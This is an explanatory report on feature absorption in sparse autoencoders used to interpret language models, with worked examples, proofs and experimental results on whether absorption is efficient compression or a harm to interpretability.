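# Is feature absorption in sparse autoencoders mostly benign? The case for reading it as optimal compression

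## What is feature absorption, and what would make it benign?

Feature absorption occurs in sparse autoencoders, the small neural networks that researchers train to break a language model's internal activity into units a person can interpret. A unit that seems to track a general concept, such as words beginning with S, does not activate on some words that fit the concept, and a unit for something narrower carries the missing information there. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the pattern in *A is for Absorption* and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested. They regard it as a failure, but later theoretical work showed that absorption lowers the loss that training minimises, so one could also read it as efficient compression that does little harm.

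### Activations, features and latents

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it holds a long list of numbers for each token, called an activation. We can picture this list as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each number. Much interpretability research starts from the hypothesis that features, the concepts a model represents, correspond to directions in this space. The activation for "short" would then contain some amount of a "starts with S" direction, plus other directions for properties such as the word's meaning and grammar.

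We can't find these directions by looking at the entries one by one, because a model seems to represent far more features than it has dimensions. It can do so if the directions overlap slightly, which does little damage as long as only a few features are present at once. Researchers call this superposition.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo it. An SAE has a large number of units called latents, usually many more than the activation has dimensions. Each latent has an encoder, which determines from the activation whether the latent fires and how strongly, and a decoder direction, which the latent adds to the output in proportion to its firing strength. For an activation x,

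z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where z lists the firing strengths, ReLU replaces negative values with zero, and x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of x. The decoder directions together make up the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights W and the offsets b to minimise, on average over many activations,

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, where S(z) is either the sum of the firing strengths (the L1 penalty) or the number of latents that fire (L0), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Some designs drop the penalty and let only a fixed number of the strongest latents fire. The objective doesn't measure whether latents match concepts or whether people can interpret them. Researchers hope that pressure towards few active latents will make each latent line up with one feature, but absorption is a case where this fails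 in a fairly systematic way.

### The absorbed solution

Chanin and colleagues say that two features form a hierarchy when one, the child, is never present without the other, the parent. For example, "short" is a child of "starts with S". An SAE with a latent available for each feature can represent the pair in two ways.

| | Intended: fires on | Intended: writes | Absorbed: fires on | Absorbed: writes |
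|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | words starting with S | "starts with S" | words starting with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| Latent 2 | "short" | "short" | "short" | "short" + "starts with S" |

Suppose the directions for "starts with S" and "short" are orthogonal unit vectors p and c, and the activation for "short" is p + c. In the intended solution, latent 1 writes p and latent 2 writes c, both at strength 1. In the absorbed solution, the encoder of latent 1 measures the activation along p − c. Since (p − c)·(p + c) = 1 − 1 = 0, latent 1 stays off, and latent 2 writes p + c alone. On an S-word that has no latent of its own, the activation is just p, and latent 1 fires as before. The two solutions produce identical reconstructions, but the absorbed one needs one active latent on "short" instead of two, and this reduction in active latents drives absorption.

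The example comes from Gemma Scope, a collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 at layer 3 fires on most tokens beginning with S, but not on "short". Latent 1085 fires on "short", "SHORT" and other variants instead. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on labelled activations, and it classified "short" as an S-word. So the model had represented the first letter, even though the latent that appeared to stand for it did not fire.

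Feature splitting looks similar, in that one latent of a small SAE gives way to several narrower latents in a larger one. One Gemma Scope SAE has separate latents for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues see no particular harm in that, since both are easy to identify and anyone who wants "starts with L" can combine them. Absorption, by contrast, leaves behind a latent that still looks like the whole concept. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, treats the difference as a small one, because absorption is splitting in which one of the narrower categories is "none of the others". This seems right as a description of the code, but "S-words other than the following" is much harder to recognise from examples than "capital L", which matters to anyone who has to name the latent.

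An SAE with too few latents develops a different distortion, called feature hedging. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single latent on artificial data with two features, where the child accompanied the parent a fifth of the time. The latent learned a blend of the two. In both the encoder and the decoder, it aligned with the child about a quarter as strongly as with the parent. Reconstruction error causes hedging, because a slightly wrong direction that partly covers both features leaves less error than an exact direction for one of them. A stronger sparsity penalty did not remove hedging in this set-up. Absorption, by contrast, occurs when the SAE has room for both features, and it gets worse as SAEs get wider. The parent latent's decoder direction still represents only the parent, but its encoder stops the latent from firing on some inputs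 where the child is present.

The word "absorption" is also used for nearly the reverse of the "short" case. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers a family such as fruit, with apple, banana and pear as children. Each child's direction is the shared fruit direction plus a remainder of its own. A dictionary can keep the shared direction and drop the remainders, which the paper calls "parent absorption". "Merging into the parent" is a less confusing name, since the general concept survives and the specific ones disappear. An appendix draws much the same distinction, between which directions a dictionary contains and the skipped cases that the metric in *A is for Absorption* counts.

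### Three things "benign" could mean

Someone who calls absorption benign might mean that it is lossless, so that other latents still carry whatever the silent latent fails to register. They might mean that it is optimal, so that no other code does better, measured either by the training objective or by the number of bits needed. Or they might mean that it leaves the SAE legible, so that it doesn't mislead someone who inspects the latents, labels them and relies on the labels. People easily confuse these claims, and most inferences from one to another are invalid.

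Losslessness holds exactly in the worked example above, where the latents' contributions add up to the same total with and without absorption. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) build an idealised model of absorption in which one latent likewise takes over both contributions. They assume that parent and child have proportional strengths wherever they occur together. This assumption matters because a latent conveys only one number, its firing strength, while a parent and a child have two. One number is enough if the ratio between their strengths never changes.

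When the ratio of the parent's strength to the child's changes, absorption becomes incomplete, which Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. They varied the parent's strength in an artificial data set while keeping the child's at 1. With the parent at 1.00, the parent latent fired faintly, at 0.22, to make up what the absorbing latent had not supplied. With the parent at 0.90 it fired at 0.12, and at 0.75 it was off. The absorbing latent's own strength barely changed (1.27, 1.27 and 1.26), so once the parent latent is off, the code still indicates that the parent is present but gives little information about its strength. Whether this is a loss depends on whether a later part of the model, or a person, needs that information.

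An optimal code is not necessarily lossless either. The objective penalizes activity, and if the penalty is high enough, the optimal code discards information. In the extreme case, the best SAE is one in which no latent ever fires. Merging into the parent is a milder, more realistic case. Suppose an activation contains both apple and banana. The merged dictionary represents this as two units of fruit, exactly as it would apple and pear, and no other latent distinguishes the two pairs. Yet Zhang and colleagues show that this code scores better on the objective than one with a latent per fruit once λ passes a certain threshold. The code with the lowest penalty among those that reconstruct activations exactly is lossless, but only because exact reconstruction was required from the start.

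Even if absorption in some SAE is both lossless and optimal, its latents may still be hard to interpret, just as a zip file is lossless and short but unreadable by eye. Someone who sees latent 6510 fire on one S-word after another will label it "starts with S", use it to detect S-words, and miss the word "short". The missing information is in latent 1085, but the natural label for that latent is "short", which gives no reason to check it for spelling.

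A mistake about spelling does no harm. Chanin and colleagues, in the hedging paper, give the slightly more worrying example of a latent for cities in the USA that skips New York and Detroit. The forum post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* gives a more serious example, in which people trust a latent that appears to track deception by the model. The usual check for absorption, described in the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is to look for inputs where a linear probe responds strongly, the latent does not, and another active latent points in the probe's direction. The labels needed to train the probe are easy to get for first letters but scarce for deception, and a person with a good set of deception labels could use the probe instead of the latent.

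### Who holds what

The strongest critics of absorption concede much of the case for optimality. Chanin and colleagues describe it as "an optimal strategy for minimizing the L1 loss" and prove that it leaves reconstruction perfect in a simple hierarchy. They also call it a "failure mode" and an "interpretability illusion", which is consistent because their complaint is about legibility. They define an interpretable latent as one that behaves the way it appears to when someone inspects its activations. An efficient latent fails that standard if it has exceptions that the inspection doesn't reveal. Another forum post, *sparsity is the enemy of feature extraction ft absorption*, similarly derives absorption from sparsity in a simplified SAE and concludes that SAEs are therefore less trustworthy for safety work.

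Dorrell's argument that absorption is optimal is a warning about SAEs rather than a defence of absorption. The paper derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy under an L1 penalty, and shows that a parent latent and a child latent that fires only alongside it cannot satisfy them unless their directions coincide. On this account, absorption and splitting are "properties imposed by the dictionary learning objective". Dorrell asks whether strange SAE behaviour reflects the network or a distortion that the SAE introduces. For hierarchies, Dorrell concludes that their absence from a dictionary is poor evidence of their absence from the network, and ends by hoping for tools with more realistic assumptions.

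Zhang and colleagues ask when a merged code is more efficient, and they too introduce absorption as a "recurring failure mode". Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the answer depends on how many latents the dictionary has and how many can be active at once. If a dictionary has only two latents to cover pet, dog and cat, the best choice is one latent for pet-plus-dog and one for pet-plus-cat, with none for pets in general. With three latents, and a high enough limit on active latents, a general pet latent can return. They saw some parent features fade and come back as SAEs grew, but only in embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and not yet in the layer-by-layer activations where absorption was first found. If they are right, absorption is a sensible response to tight limits on latents and need not be permanent. That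 is in tension with Dorrell's result, although the two analyses use different objectives. Dorrell's penalizes every unit of activity, while theirs limits how many latents may fire and applies no penalty below that limit.

Researchers also disagree about whether the parent-and-child picture is accurate. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) argues that absorption is an overlap between two of the model's own concepts, neither of which contains the other.

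None of these authors calls absorption benign. The closest to a defence is a LessWrong comment by jiaxing wu, who asks why anyone should think absorption "pathological". The commenter suggests that an SAE with too few latents to learn every feature would plausibly separate some children and leave the rest mixed into a parent. If people label a latent "starts with e" when it really means "starts with e and is not *elephant*", the commenter adds, the labelling method may be at fault. This has some merit, because whether a latent misleads depends on what the reader takes it to mean. A commenter under *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* similarly holds that we can understand what an encoder responds to only in the context of all the other latents. But somebody would have to find the exceptions before a better label could list them. The label on the "elephant" latent would also need correcting,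 since that latent's output now includes "starts with e".

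## Why does training for sparsity produce absorption?

In the "short" example, the absorbed solution reconstructs the activation as well as the intended one with less activity, so the sparsity penalty favours it. Absorption adds no reconstruction error if parent and child have fixed strengths and the child never occurs without the parent. Language models probably don't meet those conditions exactly, and when they don't, absorption can add error.

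### The saving on one input

In the earlier example, p and c are orthogonal and have length 1. If each feature has its own latent, the input p + c has a penalty of 2 under either L0 or L1.

With absorption, a single latent covers the input, so the L0 penalty is 1. The L1 penalty also depends on the length of the latent's decoder vector, because a latent with a longer vector can fire more weakly and produce the same output. Unless that length is restricted, training could shrink the penalty by making decoder weights huge and firing strengths tiny, with no gain in sparsity. The forum post *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* describes a common remedy, rescaling every decoder vector to length 1 at each training step. Since p and c are perpendicular and have length 1, p + c has length √2. The absorbing latent therefore has the decoder vector (p + c)/√2 and fires at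 strength √2, which gives an L1 penalty of about 1.41 instead of the 2 for separate p and c latents.

Absorption therefore halves the penalty on such an input under L0 and cuts it by 29% under L1. It doesn't change the penalty on inputs that contain only the parent.

Because the child c never occurs without the parent p, an SAE with two latents has only two kinds of input to cover, p and p + c, and can give each its own latent. If c also occurred alone, there would be three kinds of input, and using one latent for p and the other for p + c would leave none for c by itself.

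### A proof for two features

Chanin and colleagues turn this comparison into a proof by moving gradually from one solution to the other. They assume orthogonal features of length 1, a strict hierarchy, an L1 penalty and an SAE without offsets. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

latent 1: encoder p − δc, decoder p

latent 2: encoder c, decoder c + δp

At δ = 0 each latent represents one feature, and at δ = 1 absorption is complete. The proof then covers the possible inputs.

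| Input | Latent 1 fires at | Latent 2 fires at | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | 1 | 0 | p |
| p + c | 1 − δ | 1 | (1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whatever latent 1 stops contributing, latent 2 adds, so the output is exact for every δ. The hierarchy rules out the remaining case, an input of c alone. If q is the probability of p + c and r the probability of p alone, the average L1 penalty is

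q(2 − δ) + r.

This falls by q for each unit of δ. As long as the child occurs at all, more absorption lowers the loss, and the minimum within this family is at δ = 1.

The proof gives a cost of 1 on p + c, while the calculation above gave √2, because the proof uses a decoder direction, c + δp, that is longer than 1 whenever δ is above zero. The conclusion still holds if the decoder is rescaled to unit length. The cost on p + c becomes (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to √2 as δ rises from 0 to 1.

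An L0 penalty, by contrast, falls only when absorption is complete. Both latents fire on p + c for every δ below 1, so the count stays at 2 until δ reaches 1, when it drops to 1. Gradient descent improves the weights by small steps downhill, and a pure count gives it no slope to follow, so SAEs that penalise L0 need a substitute. JumpReLU SAEs set any latent below a threshold strength to zero and smooth out the step at that threshold during training, as *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025) describes.

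A proof sketch from the MATS research training programme makes the same argument with "elephant" as the child and "animal" as the parent, and extends it to other ways of adding up firing strengths. Under a general p-norm, the sparsity penalty on the joint input falls from 2^(1/p) to 1 (here p is the exponent, not the parent direction). The sketch's formula for partial values of δ is exact only for L1, but it is correct at the two endpoints, which is enough to show that the penalty falls. The sketch also explains intuitively why reconstruction doesn't suffer, since anyone who knows that "elephant" is active can infer "animal".

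Both arguments compare solutions within one hand-picked family, so neither rules out a better dictionary outside it. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, reports a stronger theorem from a research agenda called MAIS. For two nested features, given the best possible firing strengths for each input, the optimal dictionary is the absorbed solution, with one direction on the parent and one on the normalised sum of parent and child. Dorrell's *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* addresses what holds for optimal dictionaries in general.

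### What small trained autoencoders learn

Proofs about a loss function don't establish that training will find its minimum, so Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had four orthogonal features in a 50-dimensional space, each with strength 1. Feature 0 was present on 25% of inputs, and features 1, 2 and 3 on 5% each. The SAE had four latents, one for each feature, and an L1 penalty of weight 0.00003.

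When the four features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, still at an overall rate of 5%, the encoder for feature 0 switched off whenever feature 1 was present, and the decoder direction for feature 1 became a mixture of both features. The SAE recovered features 2 and 3 as cleanly as before. Since little else had changed, this is good evidence that the hierarchy caused the absorption. In a follow-up forum post on the same set-up, the absorbing latent fired at 1.42, almost exactly √2, on one input with both features, while the parent latent was at zero.

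The size of the penalty hardly matters in this case. At these rates, absorption lowers the average L1 term for the two latents from 0.30 to about 0.27, which reduces the loss by less than a millionth after multiplying by the penalty weight λ. Training still produced absorption because the reconstruction error is the same either way. When absorption doesn't increase reconstruction error, lowering λ should slow it rather than prevent it.

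The result also holds when each parent feature has several children. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used a tree of such features. A standard SAE again learned parent latents that did not activate when their children were active, and its parent and child decoder directions were very similar.

Absorption doesn't depend on an explicit sparsity penalty either. Chanin and colleagues tested a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, with an average of k per input. They used 12 features and set k to 2. Ten features occurred independently on 15% of inputs, the parent on 40%, and the child on 60% of the inputs that contained the parent. This gave an average of 2.14 active features per input, slightly more than the SAE could represent with separate latents. Absorption removes one active latent from the 24% of inputs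 that contain the child, which lowers the average to 1.90, within the limit. The SAE did learn absorption, which improves reconstruction here because each freed slot can go to another feature.

An SAE with spare latents can combine even unrelated features. In *Broken Latents*, chanind and Till (2024) trained an SAE with eight latents on four independent features, each present on 20% of inputs. Besides latents for single features, the SAE learned a latent for features 0 and 1 together, and the separate latents for those two features stayed off when the combined one fired. Two such features coincide by chance on 4% of inputs, which was apparently often enough for training to favor a dedicated latent. A hierarchy makes absorption possible without spare latents, but training for sparsity favors combining features wherever they occur together.

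### When the child sometimes occurs alone

Real concepts may not form strict hierarchies. In some contexts where spelling plays no role, a model might represent "short" with little or no "starts with S" in the activation.

In the proof's family of solutions, the SAE outputs c + δp when the input is c alone. The added parent component produces a squared error of δ². On inputs that contain both parent and child, absorption reduces the sparsity penalty by an amount proportional to δ. When δ is small, δ² is much smaller still, so a little absorption always lowers the total loss. The amount of absorption depends on the penalty weight and on how rarely the child occurs by itself.

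When Chanin and colleagues let feature 1 occur without feature 0 in 5% of its appearances, the parent latent no longer switched off on inputs with both features, but it fired at 0.67 instead of 1. The follow-up post describes the same kind of test at two penalty weights. On inputs with both features, the parent latent fired at 0.61 with a weight of 0.005 and did not fire with a weight of 0.02.

At the higher penalty, the absorbing latent fired at 1.40 when parent and child were both present and at 0.70 when only the child was. If its decoder direction was an equal mix of the two features, it reconstructed the child alone as half child and half parent, with a squared error of about 0.5, the smallest possible with that direction. The latent's encoder had also picked up some of the parent direction, which the post does not explain. The encoder may need this component to tell the two cases apart.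 A latent that responded only to the child would fire equally strongly in both, and at 1.40 it would add the full parent feature to the reconstruction even when only the child was present.

So with absorption the reconstruction is no longer exact, although how strongly the latent activates still distinguishes the two cases. Someone who looks only at which latents are active would miss the difference.

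### When the parent's strength varies

Absorption also has a drawback when the parent feature's strength varies and the child's doesn't. The arithmetic in the following example is original to this report.

Suppose the child always has size 1 and the parent has size 1 or 2 with equal probability, so child inputs are p + c half the time and 2p + c the other half. The parent also occurs alone, so one latent must write pure p. The other latent can absorb some of the parent. The options for child inputs under an L0 penalty are as follows.

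| Code | Latents active on p + c | Latents active on 2p + c | Mean squared error | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2λ |
| Partial absorption | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.5λ |
| Full absorption | 1 | 1 | 0.073 | 0.073 + λ |

With partial absorption, the absorbing latent always writes p + c. The parent latent stays off when the parent feature has size 1, and it adds the missing p when the feature has size 2. An encoder of p − c does this because it gives 0 on the smaller input and 1 on the larger.

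With full absorption, one latent has to cover two inputs that point in different directions. Its best direction is the one that leaves the least squared error on average, which is the main eigenvector of the matrix of average products

[2.5 1.5; 1.5 1].

That direction is roughly 0.85p + 0.53c, and the remaining error is the smaller eigenvalue, (3.5 − √11.25)/2 ≈ 0.073. This is only about 2% of the inputs' average squared length, but the errors are systematic. The SAE reconstructs p + c as 1.17p + 0.72c and 2p + c as 1.89p + 1.17c, so the child seems to get stronger with the parent, although its size is the same in both inputs.

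Full absorption gives a lower loss than partial absorption when 0.073 + λ < 1.5λ, or λ above about 0.146. Below that, partial absorption is best. Separate latents are never the best option, whatever the penalty. The 0.146 threshold depends on the sizes of the features in this example, because squared error grows with the square of their size while the count of latents doesn't. Under an L1 penalty the threshold is several times higher, because L1 penalizes a top-up in proportion to its strength, so a weak one adds little to the loss.

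This explains the partial absorption that Chanin and colleagues saw when they varied the parent's strength. Their absorbing latent fired at about 1.27 regardless of that strength. If its decoder direction has length 1 and it supplies one full unit of the child, it also supplies √(1.27² − 1) ≈ 0.78 of the parent. When the parent is at 1.00, that leaves 0.22 for the parent latent, which is how strongly it fired. The calculation fits the result at 0.90 equally well. At 0.75, the absorbing latent alone supplies slightly too much of the parent, and the parent latent can't subtract the excess because latents can't fire negatively. In effect, the absorbing latent represents the part of the parent that is nearly always present, and the parent latent represents the part that varies.

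This arrangement would be less useful under L0 if the parent's strength varied continuously. The parent latent would then contribute something on almost every child input, so the SAE would save few active latents, whereas under L1 most of the saving would remain. An L0 penalty therefore pushes the SAE harder towards either absorbing fully and accepting some error or keeping the parent latent on.

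None of this applies if parent and child always grow in proportion, but it isn't clear how often this happens in language models. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a collection of artificial data for testing SAEs, makes the child's strength independent of the parent's by default but has an option to scale one with the other. The rationale for the option is that independence may be unrealistic for many natural concepts. For example, a feature for a particular dog breed should fire more strongly when "dog" does. This argument is based on plausibility, not measurement. If it is right, lossless absorption would be more common than the experiments with varying parents suggest.

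### Tying the encoder to the decoder

Absorption requires latents whose encoder and decoder directions differ. The parent latent has encoder direction p − c and decoder direction p, while the absorbing latent has encoder direction c and decoder direction p + c. The follow-up post therefore tried a tied SAE, in which each latent must use the same direction for both.

Tying the encoder to the decoder removed absorption in the four-feature experiment, and the SAE recovered the true features. In a tied SAE without encoder offsets, a latent that writes (p + c)/√2 must also read that direction, so it fires at about 0.71 when the parent occurs alone and wrongly adds some of the child to the reconstruction. The parent latent reads p, so it fires at 1 on p + c instead of staying silent. The combined latent therefore causes errors and no longer saves a unit of activity. The fix also worked with ten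 features in nine dimensions, where directions have to overlap, although the reconstruction was no longer perfect.

Tying the weights worked less well on a language model. chanind and Till report that tied SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B still had latents that seemed to mix features. They looked for the cause in an artificial data set with 20 features and an SAE with only five latents. When features 5 and 7 each required feature 12, which was too weak to get its own latent, the latents for 5 and 7 each included part of it. This is hedging, and tying the weights doesn't prevent it. They think SAEs for language models are almost certainly in this position.

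Commonly used SAEs have untied weights, so a latent's encoder and decoder can point in different directions, as absorption requires. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) compared each latent's encoder and decoder by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average was about 0.8 in most layers of the Gemma Scope SAEs for Gemma 2 9B and about 0.55 in early layers, and it was lower throughout in a set of SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. In the fully absorbed two-feature solution, the value is 0.71 for both latents. A parent latent with exceptions for k children, all orthogonal and of equal size, would have a cosine of 1/√(1 + k), or 0.5 for three children. The measured values are consistent with a good deal of absorption, but they don't show how much there is, because encoders also differ from decoders to cancel interference between overlapping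 features. Chanin and colleagues suggest using the asymmetry to detect absorption but acknowledge that it may have other causes.

### Does training reach the cheapest code?

Tang and colleagues explain absorption without any saving in sparsity. They look for partial minima of the reconstruction error alone, which are settings that can't be improved by changing only the encoder or only the decoder, so training may stall there. They prove that these minima exist for many patterns in which one latent responds to several features. They also show that if one latent can cover a family of concepts, such as four dog breeds, then some encoder can give one breed its own latent and leave the other three together. On this view, absorption happens when training gets stuck at a solution with avoidable error.

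The theory doesn't fit the toy experiments well. The four-feature SAE showed absorption while reconstructing its inputs almost perfectly, so it wasn't stuck at a point with high error. Absorption also grew when the penalty increased. The analysis relies on an approximation that counts only inputs with a single active feature, which leaves out the inputs where features occur together and absorption reduces the sparsity penalty. Traps may still contribute to absorption in large SAEs, where training has many more ways to go wrong, but they aren't needed to explain the basic pattern.

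Plascencia's experiments give a better reason for caution about assuming that training finds the best code. They used 256 features in 64 dimensions, with strengths between 1 and 2, and varied the share of features in parent-child pairs, the penalty weight and the number of latents. The two-feature theorem suggests that many latents should merge two features, but no latent came close enough to a mixture of two features to count as a merge, either in the 200 SAEs or in another 3,300 that Plascencia trained with a faster procedure.

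However, these SAEs didn't find the separate features either. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with codes 10 to 28 times as dense as the true ones. In one setting without hierarchy, about 120 of the 256 latents fired on a typical input that contained about eight features. Absorption is hard to look for in an SAE whose latents mostly don't match features. Plascencia suggests that the plain ReLU design with an L1 penalty might be part of the problem, and results from Tang and colleagues fit this. On their artificial benchmark, with 1,000 features in 768 dimensions, a plain ReLU SAE recovered none of the features to the required accuracy, while one that kept a fixed number of active latents recovered about 85%.

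## Does the best possible dictionary always absorb?

Training doesn't always reach the optimal code, so it helps to ask what that code would be. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* shows, without assuming anything about which features the data contain, that an optimal dictionary under the L1 penalty can't have separate latents for a strict parent and child. Absorption is one way to avoid that combination, but not the only one.

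### What an optimum has to satisfy

Dorrell studies an idealised problem, dictionary learning, in which there is no encoder. The firing strengths on each input can take any non-negative values, and every decoder direction has length 1. At an optimum, no small change to the code lowers the loss. This is true of every local minimum as well as the best one, so the resulting condition also covers the places where training might settle. For each latent d,

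−cos θ_d ∈ convex hull of { z̄ / |min z̄| , over inputs where latent d is off }.

The left side lists the cosines between latent d's decoder direction and the directions of all the latents, with the signs reversed. On the right, z̄ lists each latent's firing strength on one input minus that latent's average. |min z̄| is the size of each latent's lowest such value across inputs. For a latent that is sometimes off, the normalised value is its strength divided by its average, minus 1, which is −1 when the latent is off and 0 when it fires at its average. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages.

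The condition is much simpler with two latents, because the hull is then just an interval. If the two are sometimes off together, latent 1 passes when

(highest strength of latent 2 while latent 1 is off) ≥ (1 − cos θ) × (average strength of latent 2),

where θ is the angle between the two decoder directions. The same must hold with the latents swapped. (The other end of the interval matters only for latents that are never off together. Dorrell found no such pairs in a language model's SAE.)

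The inequality follows from a small change to the two latents. Suppose we add ε times direction 1 to direction 2, and lower latent 1's strength by ε times latent 2's strength on every input, so that the output stays the same. Latent 1's average strength falls by ε times latent 2's average. Direction 2 is now longer by a factor of about 1 + ε cos θ, so when we rescale it to length 1, latent 2 must fire more strongly by that factor. The sum of the two average strengths therefore falls by about ε(1 − cos θ) times latent 2's average.

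Latent 1 can't go below zero, which is a problem if latent 2 fires at strength M on some input where latent 1 is off. To allow the subtraction there, the code has to raise latent 1 by εM on every input, which adds εM to the loss. The decoder's offset b removes this constant from the output. If M is smaller than (1 − cos θ) times latent 2's average, the overall change still lowers the loss, so the original code wasn't optimal.

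### Why a parent and its child fail

If a parent latent and a child latent have perpendicular directions and the child fires only alongside the parent, the child's strength is always 0 when the parent is off. The right-hand side of the inequality is the child's average strength, which is positive, so the pair fails the inequality. It would pass only if cos θ were 1, meaning the two latents had the same direction. At right angles, the trade above is the first small step of the two-feature proof by Chanin and colleagues. Dorrell's result extends the argument to any angle and to dictionaries with many other latents.

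In the four-feature toy data, the parent is on for 25% of inputs and the child for 5%. When the child latent absorbs the parent, the parent latent fires on the 20% of inputs where only the parent is present, and the absorbing latent fires on the other 5%, so they never fire together. While the parent latent is off, the absorbing latent reaches 20 times its own average. The inequality requires only 0.29 times the average, because the two latents' directions are 45 degrees apart. While the absorbing latent is off, the parent latent reaches 5 times its average, which also satisfies the inequality.

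Mutually exclusive latents are generally easy to stabilise. Dorrell proves that a code with one latent per category is stable when the directions are perpendicular, provided that some inputs contain no category. If every category is absent at least half the time, the code is stable for any arrangement of directions. Feature splitting also makes latents mutually exclusive, by replacing a "dog" latent with one latent per breed. An optimal dictionary for a strict hierarchy could therefore contain no parent latent, and the condition doesn't determine whether it splits or absorbs. If the dictionary has too few latents for every breed, or if some dogs belong to no particular breed, a latent for "the other dogs" is the natural choice.

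Leaving the child out of the dictionary doesn't fully solve the problem either. Dorrell derives a similar condition for whatever the dictionary fails to reconstruct. If the dictionary has a latent for "dog" and none for "labrador", the optimal "dog" direction includes some of the labrador direction, an effect called feature hedging, even if the two features are perpendicular in the model.

A single exception to the hierarchy can change the result. In the toy data, where the child's average strength is 0.05, an unabsorbed pair with perpendicular directions passes the stability test if the child occurs without its parent on just one input, at strength 1. The pair still fails if the child occurs alone only at strengths below 0.05. One strong exception seems a weak basis for calling a code stable.

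Passing the test doesn't guarantee that the code is optimal. The trade behind the inequality keeps the output exact on every input, so the test misses the partial absorption described earlier, which lowers the loss by accepting a small error where the child occurs alone. Dorrell says the conditions are necessary but not sufficient. They rule out some dictionaries, but an ordinary correlated pair can pass and still absorb.

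Dorrell also tested the two-latent condition by training a two-latent dictionary on artificial data with various angles between the underlying features. Each latent stayed with its own feature only at angles the condition allowed.

### With unlimited latents, one per data point

Absorption gives a frequent combination of features its own latent. Demian Till argued in a 2024 forum post that an SAE with enough latents should encode combinations of features instead of the features themselves. Dorrell works out what follows if the number of latents is unlimited.

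Suppose two latents with different directions fire on some input. Their contributions form two sides of a triangle, and the reconstruction is the third side. The L1 penalty is the total length of the first two sides, which is always more than the length of the third. A new latent in the direction of the reconstruction would therefore give the same output with a smaller penalty. The drop from 2 to √2 on an input with a parent and a child is one example, but the argument doesn't require a hierarchy. With enough latents, every input should have exactly one active latent, and a dictionary with one latent per data point reaches the lowest possible loss.

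Some data need fewer latents. Inputs in the same direction from the decoder's offset b can share a latent, even if their distances from b differ. Inputs within a distance λ of b need none, because representing them would add more to the sparsity penalty than it would remove from the reconstruction error. Dorrell trained a 30-latent dictionary on two-dimensional data in the shape of a cross, and only four latents fired, one for each arm. The same reasoning explains why some language-model SAEs have pairs of frequently active latents pointing in opposite directions. A single feature that is present more than half the time has data on both sides of the best offset, so it gets two latents.

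The paper says that splitting continues "*ad infinitum*", while its ICML 2026 abstract says that larger SAEs can stop splitting. The two claims are compatible because splitting stops once each ray has a latent. An SAE trained on a language model is unlikely to reach that point, since the model's activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions and two tokens in different contexts would rarely lie on exactly the same ray.

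The optimal dictionary, a list of stored activations, has a lower loss than any dictionary of concepts but would be close to useless for interpretation. It would have different latents for "short" in one sentence and "short" in another, and no latent for the word "short" itself or for words beginning with S. It also wouldn't reproduce the activations exactly, because the best firing strength for each input is λ below the exact value.

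I think this greatly weakens the inference that absorption must be harmless because it is optimal. By the same reasoning, memorising the data would be harmless too. A better argument is that real SAEs have a limited number of latents and have to share them between inputs, so absorption is a sensible way to use them. But this argument relies on the limit to keep the dictionary useful, and the objective doesn't penalise adding latents. Judging whether absorption is efficient overall requires a measure that includes what the objective leaves out, such as the number of latents.

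### Testing the condition on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the pairwise condition on an SAE with 24,576 latents, trained on layer 8 of GPT-2 small using OpenWebText. On a sample of 65,024 tokens from that dataset, about 3,700 latents fired on more than 0.5% of tokens, which makes 14 million ordered pairs. None violated the condition. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2% gave 77 million pairs, still with no violations.

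To check that the test could fail, Dorrell applied the same SAE to activations from other layers. The table also shows how much of the variation in the activations the SAE failed to reconstruct. A value above 1 means the SAE did worse than always predicting the average.

| Layer | Variance not reconstructed | Violating pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 146 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 22 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 0.14 | 0 |
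| 9 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 3 |

Every violation was a strict hierarchy, in which one latent never fired without another. But most look like artefacts of using an SAE outside its proper range. Of the 22 at layer 6, 18 had the same parent, a latent for tokens near the start of a text. At layer 8, this latent fires on 6–38% of the tokens at each of the first 40 positions. At layer 6, it fires on all of them, so any latent that fires only early in a text becomes its "child".

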